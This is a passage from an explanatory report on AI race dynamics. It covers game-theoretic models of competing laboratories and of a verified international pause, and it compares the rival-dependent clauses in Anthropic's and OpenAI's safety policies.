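Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams, more enmity and more information can make the race more dangerous. In their model, when two teams are total enemies and skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If both teams know each other's skill and their own, the average chance rises to 67%, because teams that see they are close in skill cut safety to win. The model leaves out time, learning and agreements, and each team chooses only once.

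#### Gan's model of competing laboratories

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models competition among three laboratories. Each puts a fixed 5% of its compute into safety research and divides the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival to it by 2.5.

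A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative risk by at least a certain amount, its hurdle:

racing laboratory's hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The prize is a share π of the industry's value, here one half, and κ, 0.075, measures how much a month's head start improves the odds. The hurdle is therefore 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule for all laboratories, the hurdle is only r, because nobody gains an advantage when everyone's dates move together and because the rule reflects all the risk, whereas a racing laboratory counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds.

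| Case | Compute for capability research | Time to the final milestone | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One of three slows to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | Not reported | 57% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
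| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one laboratory achieves only 27% of the reduction that the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three, which is a reason not to expect too much from voluntary delays like Anthropic's. But Gan's model assumes three laboratories, an 18-month race and a 75% risk at full speed, all taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario. He also chose κ so that the laboratories would put half their compute into research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the prize accounts for less of the difference.

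Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but sets no penalties and leaves companies free to choose their speed. In the model, raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk of the race only from 75% to about 54%, because the laboratories respond by racing faster.

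### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The old promise was weaker than it looked, because earlier versions of the policy already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, as a supporter who had pushed for the change points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

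Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a different kind of clause, which OpenAI described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI made an older promise in its 2018 charter, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

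| Policy | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when leading | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delays development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
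| Anthropic, when a rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and no more costly to adopt | Makes a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily delay |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements |
| OpenAI, charter | A safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to AGI first | Stops competing and starts assisting |

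Anthropic's clauses make it more careful when it is ahead or when its rivals are careful. OpenAI's framework may allow it to be less careful when a rival is careless, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this when OpenAI introduced it. To make such an adjustment, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

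#### Can a developer know its rank well enough?

OpenAI's framework has the easiest condition to check, because a release is public and outsiders can test many of its safeguards. Anthropic's commitment to delay when leading is much harder to apply. Its November statement about AI-accelerated progress suggests that it may already meet the capability part, but it is unclear whether the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

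Public scores cannot provide that evidence. If the difference between two ECI scores has a standard error of one to 2.5 points, a developer must lead by about 1.6 to 4.1 points to be 95% confident that it is ahead, which is roughly one to two months of progress at the mid-2026 pace. But developers have kept finished models unreleased for as long as seven months, so a developer with a two-month public lead could still be level with or behind a rival. Expert opinion can also be wrong, as SemiAnalysis's forecast about Google was.

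Anthropic admits in its policy that it often won't know whether a condition applies and will have to use its judgement. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The six-week delay shows that Anthropic can act without proving that it leads, but outsiders can't easily enforce a commitment that rests on judgement.

OpenAI's charter has the vaguest condition, giving "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Applying it means judging whether a rival is likely to reach AGI in that time and whether that rival shares OpenAI's values. A company has an obvious interest in answering no to both questions.

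Evaluators with access to several companies' internal models could judge the order better than any of the companies could. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to require them at other developers. But the evaluators would need to be careful about what they disclose, because Armstrong and his colleagues' result suggests that telling two close rivals how close they are could make both less cautious. It would be safer to report only whether one company has a large lead.

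The commitments may soon change again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a policy framework on the speed of AI research, alongside its rules on releasing dangerous models.

### A pause between states

Two governments could avoid the problem of one-sided restraint by pausing together, but each would still have to worry that the other was secretly continuing. The response window is then the time a country has to discover the breach and restart its own development before the other gains a decisive advantage.

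Gan measures the window by how long a follower would need to reach a paused leader's level. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause. But both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later can run faster. The window shrinks to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 after two, even though neither country's models have improved.

#### Why cooperation ends at month 18.9

Gan assigns the same values to both countries. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a race 1.0, and a secret advance that the other side does not answer 3.2. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of a race. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay as long as:

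p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32%. If inspectors find breaches at an average rate of m a month, their chance of finding one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting that to 32% gives m = 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Restraint gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5. The shortest window that works is therefore 27 × 0.383/1.5, or 6.89 months.

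| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of restraint after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the window reaches 6.89 months, and restraint is worth no more to either country than racing. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

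#### What verification changes

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| A country needs one month to restart after finding a breach | 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
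| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. In the second row, cooperation lasts almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause, and a secret programme started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause ended. Cheaper monitoring could also make an agreement possible between near equals. A follower with the leader's compute would take 4.4 months to catch up, and if monitoring cost half as much, a window of only 3.45 months would be enough for an agreement.

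Verified safety research helps because it makes restraint more valuable without making cheating more attractive. Inspectors also need to find a breach before the follower catches up. Taking ten months to find one would be acceptable at the start of the pause, but too slow for a breach that begins a year in, which lets the follower catch up in 8.61 months.

The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. With the much higher risks of his catastrophe scenario, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breach, so its threat to restart is not credible. Even in the main example, enough monitoring to deter cheating would fail to detect 68% of breaches in time, so a government that feared a single successful breach would want far more monitoring.

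The example also assumes that a country loses something decisive as soon as a rival overtakes its paused models. If only reaching the final milestone first mattered, the follower's cheating would fail, because the leader has far more research capacity and would still get there first after restarting on schedule at month 36.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would happen only in audited clusters. The two countries could also use the chip counts to enforce a limit on new chips. The limit would keep the response window from shrinking, but it would leave their companies with less computing power for both customers and research.
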